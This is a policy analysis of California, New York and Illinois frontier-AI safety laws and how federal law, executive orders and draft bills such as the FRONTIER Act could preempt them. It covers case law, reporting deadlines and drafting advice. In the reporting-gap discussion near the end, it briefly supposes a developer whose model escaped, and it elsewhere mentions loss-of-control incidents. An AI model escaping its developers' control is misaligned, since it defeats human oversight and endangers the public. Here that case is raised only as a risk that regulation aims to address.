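SB 53 alone would be a weak precedent for national policy. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the California Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois's audits partly solve that problem, but they only check whether a company follows its own framework. OpenAI describes the state laws as a foundation for federal legislation, not the endpoint.

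In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) critiques OpenAI's blueprint and points out that Congress could override state laws immediately, while federal testing methods and qualified assessors might take years to develop. Developers could spend those years with no working state or federal rules. Khan adds that the state laws, the EU code and the voluntary commitments OpenAI wants to build on don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so combining them would take substantial work.

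Matching laws also provide less evidence than different ones. Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* argues that states working in parallel come up with ideas a single regulator never would, and that Congress should set a minimum that states can exceed. If every state passed the same text, Congress would learn only how one design performed. Lehane warns states against "policy creep" beyond the shared elements, yet the audits he praises in Illinois began as an addition to what California and New York required.

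### The case against state rules, and the replies

Many opponents of state AI rules worry that the rules will conflict. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that patchworks of rules for other digital technologies have proved costly, confusing and self-defeating. In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), the economist Patrick McLaughlin compares state AI rules to the tollbooths that slowed shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* cites a count of 1,200 bills introduced across the 50 states in 2025.

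That count includes AI bills on many subjects. The three frontier laws have the same basic definitions, and a developer can comply with all of them at once. For example, a company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too.

The tollbooth comparison works better for fees. In a hypothetical case where every state opened an office like New York's for $5 million a year and eight large developers split the bill equally, each developer would pay about $31 million a year. That is about 6 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but less than 0.2 percent for one that takes in $20 billion. States could avoid much of this expense by accepting each other's registrations and audits.

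Another objection is that one or two large states would end up governing everyone, even though people in Texas can't vote out a California legislator. Thierer argues in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." The objection is a serious one against SB 27, since limiting research at the largest developers could slow AI progress for the whole country. It is weaker against disclosure rules, which leave companies free to build and sell what they like.

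The risks cross state lines, and Congress can override California if it agrees on a law. Daniel Didech, the lead sponsor of SB 315 in the Illinois House, said that states "shouldn't be doing this" and that a federal approach would be best, but his bill gave Illinois protections that Congress had not provided.

The spread of California's incident definition supports the concern that weak first drafts become fixed. Bailey's case for starting with disclosure, in the American Enterprise Institute report of October 2026, suggests that disclosure requirements are the safest provisions to copy. A duty to publish test results doesn't commit a state to any particular test, so it should stay useful longer than a duty to run a specific one.

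Ziosi and colleagues point out that waiting for a better draft also has risks. They want California to build on SB 53 with better outside evaluation, fuller information about incidents, and a response to AI that can improve itself. Newsom's November proposals show that the state is willing to revise its first draft, but those revisions won't change the copies in New York and Illinois. A state that borrows a definition should let an agency update it or set a date by which legislators must review it.

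States also have few technical experts. Lehane argues that states shouldn't make national security decisions or carry out highly technical reviews, because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. That is a good reason to leave some tests, such as those of nuclear weapons knowledge, to the federal government. But state officials don't need classified information to check whether a developer ran a promised test, published its report or disclosed an incident on time.

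Federal agencies may be short-staffed too. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release a model without penalty if the federal testing center ran out of time or staff to evaluate it. Because there are so few frontier developers to oversee, states could pool their money to hire one shared team of specialists.

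## Fitting a state standard to federal law

Congress can displace a state's frontier AI law, and a court can strike one down as unconstitutional, but a president can't do either by executive order. The risk to existing state laws therefore comes mainly from bills in Congress, and how much of a state law would stay in force depends on a few words in each bill.

### When federal law displaces state law

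Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, a conflicting state law. Preemption can be express, meaning Congress wrote it into the statute, or implied, meaning a court infers it from what the statute does.

Courts can read an express preemption clause broadly. A 1978 law barred states from enforcing rules "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court held that those words blocked state guidelines on how airlines advertised fares. A federal clause about state laws "relating to AI development" might also block a state incident reporting rule, even though filing a report doesn't change how anyone trains a model.

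A court can find implied preemption when federal law occupies a whole field. In 1983, the Supreme Court held that federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety, but it still let California halt new nuclear plants because the state's reason was economic. No federal statute occupies the field of frontier AI safety.

A court can also find that federal law preempts a state law when a company can't obey both, or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. A stricter state rule doesn't necessarily create either conflict. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers v. Paul* (1963), the Court let California demand more oil in avocados than a federal rule did, since growers could meet both standards. A developer can likewise meet both a 15-day federal reporting deadline and a 72-hour state one.

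Whether a federal rule overrides a stricter state one can depend on why the federal rule is lenient. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints, so the Court blocked a lawsuit that would have made airbags compulsory. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a lawsuit over a drug's warning label because federal approval of the label set only a minimum. If a federal AI rule were written to let developers choose their own safeguards, a state rule requiring a particular one could be blocked, as the airbag lawsuit was.

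None of this currently threatens SB 53 or its copies, because there is no federal frontier AI statute for them to obstruct. Pozza, Scott and White describe New York's law as "in tension" with the Trump administration's efforts to replace state laws with federal legislation, but that tension doesn't preempt the law, because Congress hasn't enacted the policy.

### Limits that apply without a federal law

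The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the matter. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

It would be hard to prove that SB 53 discriminates against out-of-state developers, because it applies the same rules to all developers and falls heavily on California's own companies. A challenger would more likely use the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

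The most useful recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs born to sows kept in very small pens, and nearly all pork sold in the state came from elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' challenge. All nine justices refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with large effects in other states, although they disagreed about how to weigh burdens against benefits.

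SB 53 seems likely to survive a challenge under that decision, because publishing a framework costs little and protecting residents from a mass-casualty attack is a substantial local benefit. SB 27, the pending bill to limit AI research, would be easier to challenge. If California capped research in a Texas data center run by a company with no California staff or customers, it would be directly regulating conduct outside the state rather than setting conditions for sales in California. Making the cap a condition of selling a model in California would make it more like the pork law.

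Disclosure rules also raise a free speech question. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could challenge a transparency report requirement on similar grounds. The state's best answer is that test results and safeguards are facts about a product, whereas the social media law required opinions on controversial subjects. A drafter can strengthen that answer by asking for measurements and procedures rather than the company's views on how dangerous AI is.

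### What an executive order can do

An executive order directs federal officials. It can tell them to sue a state, write a report or change how they use a power Congress has given them, but it can't repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one.

President Trump's order of December 2025 used several of these methods. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that the order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome," and the Commerce Department to list problematic ones. The order also threatened to restrict broadband and other grants to states with AI laws. An agency can attach new conditions to a grant only if Congress has allowed them, so a state that lost money could challenge the decision in court.

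The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. An agency can preempt state law by regulation, but only within the authority Congress has given it, as the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986). Congress hasn't clearly given the commission authority over AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the group's view that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. That is right about presidents but too broad about agencies, because Congress could give an agency that power.

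By mid-June 2026, the White House had given no sign that it had sued a state or withheld money under the order. States had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, and some came from Republicans. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state Senate, told the Associated Press that her state was "pretty independent."

The main court dispute since then concerns Colorado, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* called the test case in October. Colorado's legislation covers AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a ruling might settle little about catastrophic risk. The December order appears to have had more effect as a threat than as law, and it didn't stop New York, Illinois or California from enacting frontier AI measures in 2026.

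### The equivalence clauses

All three states included an equivalence clause to prepare for a future federal rule. Under this clause, a state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
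| Who designates the federal rule | Office of Emergency Services, by regulation | The state regulator | Emergency management agency, after consulting the Attorney General |
| What the federal rule can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Framework, audit and incident duties |
| Must the federal rule require audits? | No | No | Yes |

In California, the office "may" designate a rule, so it could decline to designate one that qualified. Illinois uses "shall," so a federal rule that meets all the conditions must be designated. New York also requires developers that choose this route to send it copies of their federal filings, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

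The Illinois General Assembly set the strictest conditions. The federal rule must have equivalent or stricter incident reporting, address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Illinois act, and require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The audit condition makes sense because Illinois treats a developer that follows the designated rule as complying with "this Act," while California treats it as complying only with the section on incidents. Without the condition, a company could argue that following a federal reporting rule excused it from Illinois's audits.

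Suppose a federal agency adopts a rule in 2028 requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours. The rule defines incidents at least as broadly as the states do but doesn't require audits. California and New York designate the rule, and a large developer chooses to follow it in both states. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

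| Government | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Federal | Report by 9 a.m. Wednesday |
| California | Nothing separate |
| New York | Send a copy of the federal report |
| Illinois | File a separate report by 9 a.m. Thursday, and continue its annual audits |

Illinois can't designate the federal rule because the rule doesn't require audits. The developer therefore has to write a second report for Illinois about the same incident, even though the federal report was due sooner and covered at least as much. Keeping the audits protects the public, but the duplicate report adds little.

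Choosing the federal rule also gives the developer less time to report than California's own rule, which allows 15 days. If the developer files both reports at 8 a.m. on Thursday, it meets the Illinois deadline but misses the federal one by 23 hours. It also violates California law, because *SB 53* makes any failure to meet the chosen federal standard a violation of the state act.

Under the same provision, California could enforce voluntary federal guidance against a developer that chose to follow it, if the state had designated that guidance.

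Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) argues that these clauses make implied preemption less likely because they let state officials reduce overlap without new legislation. This argument is plausible against a claim that state law obstructs a federal program, but it would be less convincing if the state refused to designate a rule that plainly qualified. The clauses offer no protection if Congress expressly preempts the state duty.

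### The federal position in December 2026

Federal officials have influenced model releases this year despite the lack of a statute. In early June, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoids creating a licensing requirement.

On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company couldn't restore until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

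These federal actions don't excuse a developer from any state duty. A state auditor could still ask whether Anthropic followed its own framework while its models were offline. State law could conflict with the export rule if, for example, it required a developer to show controlled technology to a foreign auditor, and the export rule would then prevail. The federal access framework can't readily serve as an equivalent rule either. The administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information, and state officials can't judge whether terms they can't see match state requirements.

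Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frontier AI frameworks, and make them liable for up to $1 million a day for violating the act's safety requirements. For three years, it would also preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

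A document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized" under the draft, with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. In practice, the draft would preempt the state laws. It could also block the testing and development controls in California's new bills, as Newsweek notes. The preemption would last three years. If the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI projects, they would be about 97 times bigger when it ended.

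The draft, which still has no bill number, drew opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Seven weeks later, the same six House members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on that bill after its referral to two committees on July 23. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress begins on January 3, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

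Anthropic has its own draft, which it had been circulating confidentially in Congress before Politico published it on October 16. Under the draft, outside evaluators wouldn't need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would override some state laws, but Anthropic told The Next Web that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

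| Federal measure | Status | Main requirements | State duties that would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Signed | None; developers may offer early access | All |
| Export controls | Commerce applied them to two Anthropic models from June 12 to July 1 | Withdrawal of those models | All, except where obeying one would break an export rule |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, not introduced | Public frameworks and incident response | Rules on use and deployment; rules specifically on development would lapse for three years |
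| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Frameworks, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Whistleblower rules, general laws and perhaps direct safety duties |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Outside evaluation; court orders against dangerous models | Unclear until Anthropic rewrites the preemption clause |

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that Democratic gains in November's midterm elections make a federal standard more likely but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

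### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stronger in several ways than the state laws it would displace. It drops the requirement that someone be hurt before a developer must report a loss of control or a theft of model weights, so OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours. Catastrophic risk would include help with a "cyber weapon," which would address the gap for human criminals who use a model to write ransomware. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued.

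A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. This partly addresses ARI's argument that a federal law should let agencies set formal standards and hold companies to them.

The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. On a simple expected-value reading, a model worth $50 billion a year could pass despite a 1 percent yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be $10 billion a year. People who bore the risk without sharing in the benefits might reasonably want a stricter test.

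The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on that ground by any other means. So officials could no longer use export controls in place of an emergency order, but they could still use them for other reasons, such as keeping technology from a foreign military.

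Under the preemption clause, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting.

| State duty | Likely result under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework or transparency report | Displaced |
| Hire an outside auditor, or register with the state | Displaced |
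| Report incidents to the state | Displaced, but attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports |
| Protect whistleblowers | Survives |
| Obey consumer protection and negligence law | Survives if the law doesn't target AI developers |
| Secure model weights, apply safeguards or limit AI research | Probably survives, because it isn't one of the three subjects |

The last row is surprising because the bill would remove the mildest state duties but might leave room for the most demanding. It would probably preempt SB 27's monthly compute reports but might not preempt its cap on research computing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office supports this narrow reading, because it describes preemption as matching the functions the federal act takes over. A developer could still argue that a state shutdown order obstructed the federal emergency system.

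The word "new" is also ambiguous. If it means adopted after the federal act, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would all survive. If it means additional to what federal law requires, states might still be able to enforce duties that match the federal ones. "Enforce" suggests that the clause also covers existing laws. Trahan's office names all three laws as targets of the clause, but courts give a statute's words more weight than its sponsors' summary. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming the state provisions it wants to displace.

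The clause also protects more companies than the act regulates. Preemption would apply to anyone who builds an AI model, but the act would require a framework only from frontier developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million over three years. Suppose a company earns $600 million a year and has spent $900 million on AI over three years. At the rental price used earlier, $900 million would pay for eight training runs of 10^26 operations. Current state law requires this company to have a framework, but under the FRONTIER Act neither the states nor the federal government could require one. The Under Secretary couldn't close this gap, because the act would allow the coverage thresholds to be raised but not lowered.

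Preemption would also start before the duties that replace it. Suppose a new Congress enacted the same text on March 1, 2027:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | State disclosure, audit and incident reporting rules lose their force |
| August 28, 2027 | Deadline for the federal incident reporting system and minimum framework requirements |
| March 1, 2028 | Large developers must have frameworks and arrange their first federal audits |

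During a gap of up to six months, a developer whose model escaped might not have to report it to any AI regulator. It would have to tell the police within 24 hours only if someone's life or physical safety was at imminent risk. State attorneys general could help enforce the new duties, but only after opting in under federal regulations that have no deadline. Congress could close the gap by delaying preemption of each state duty until its federal replacement takes effect.

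### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

A federal floor sets minimum duties and lets states add stricter ones. A ceiling prevents states from going further.

The best case for a federal ceiling on state standards is that a state limit on training would affect people who can't vote in that state, and that separate regulators could issue incompatible orders. During a cyberattack, for example, California might order a developer to take a model offline while federal agencies were using it to repair hospital networks. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork."

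A ceiling can also be worth accepting as part of a bargain. Companies have more reason to support strict federal rules if they no longer have to prepare for 50 sets of state rules. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers and emergency powers go beyond anything a state has enacted for frontier AI. If insisting on a floor would stop Congress from passing these measures, the public might be less protected.

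The best argument for a federal floor is that the first federal law will contain mistakes. California's incident definition looked workable until July 2026, and the state legislature can now amend it without waiting for Congress. If a federal ceiling had the same fault, no state could fix it until Congress acted. States also provide a backup if federal officials lack the staff or the will to enforce the law. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said the June draft would turn today's floor "into a federal ceiling" and stop states from responding to new harms.

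California and Illinois accept the case for uniform rules within their own borders. California's SB 53 bars cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. But both legislatures meet every year and have already passed frontier AI laws, while Congress has not passed one.

A federal ceiling on state rules is much easier to justify for paperwork than for safety protections. Fifty different state incident forms would add little safety, so Congress could reasonably require one federal form and have the reports shared with the states. Replacing a state audit with a federal one is reasonable if the federal audit is at least as demanding and has already begun. Where Congress has set no rule, such as on securing a smaller company's dangerous model, a ceiling would remove state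 protections without replacing them.

### Making a state standard more durable

A state can't stop Congress from displacing its law, but it can limit how much of the law it loses. SB 53's provisions are severable, so if a court strikes down one, the rest remain in force. Severability helps less when one duty depends on another. SB 53's main security duty exists only as part of the framework, so it might be lost if Congress displaced the framework duty. If a state put the duty to protect unpublished weights in a separate section, that duty could remain in force.

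The equivalence clause should also work one duty at a time. The 60-day limit below is only illustrative:

> The agency must decide within 60 days of a developer's request whether a federal requirement is at least as protective as a duty in this act. If it is, complying with the federal requirement satisfies only that duty. The developer must send the agency a copy of anything it files under the federal requirement. If the federal requirement ends or becomes unenforceable, the state duty applies again immediately.

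In the 2028 example, this would let Illinois accept the federal incident report and keep its audits. The deadline would address a complaint that state officials were ignoring a suitable federal rule. The last sentence would prevent a gap if a court struck down the federal rule or Congress repealed it.

SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply "to the extent" that federal law preempts it. That wording leaves the state law on the books, so officials could enforce it again after a temporary preemption, such as the Great American AI Act's three-year one, ends. A legislature that repealed its law when Congress acted would have to pass it again.

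SB 53 is also weaker than it needs to be because it doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If such a contract forbade a company to disclose a model's test results, the company could leave them out of its transparency report even if Congress had passed no law allowing it. Secrecy may be justified for a military system, but drafters should limit the exception to classified work and require companies to tell the state when they rely on it.

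To withstand a Commerce Clause challenge, the law should apply to developers that offer models in the state or do the regulated work there. The legislature should also record the local harm it wants to prevent and why a less burdensome rule wouldn't prevent it. A court could then weigh the burden on interstate commerce against specific benefits, such as protecting the state's hospitals and power grid.

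States can also rely on powers that Congress is less likely to remove. The FRONTIER Act would preserve their authority over the AI systems that state agencies buy and use. A state could refuse to buy a model unless its developer had passed an independent security test. This condition wouldn't bind a company that sold nothing to the state, but it would give developers that wanted to sell to the state a commercial reason to meet the standard, even if Congress took away the state's power to require it.
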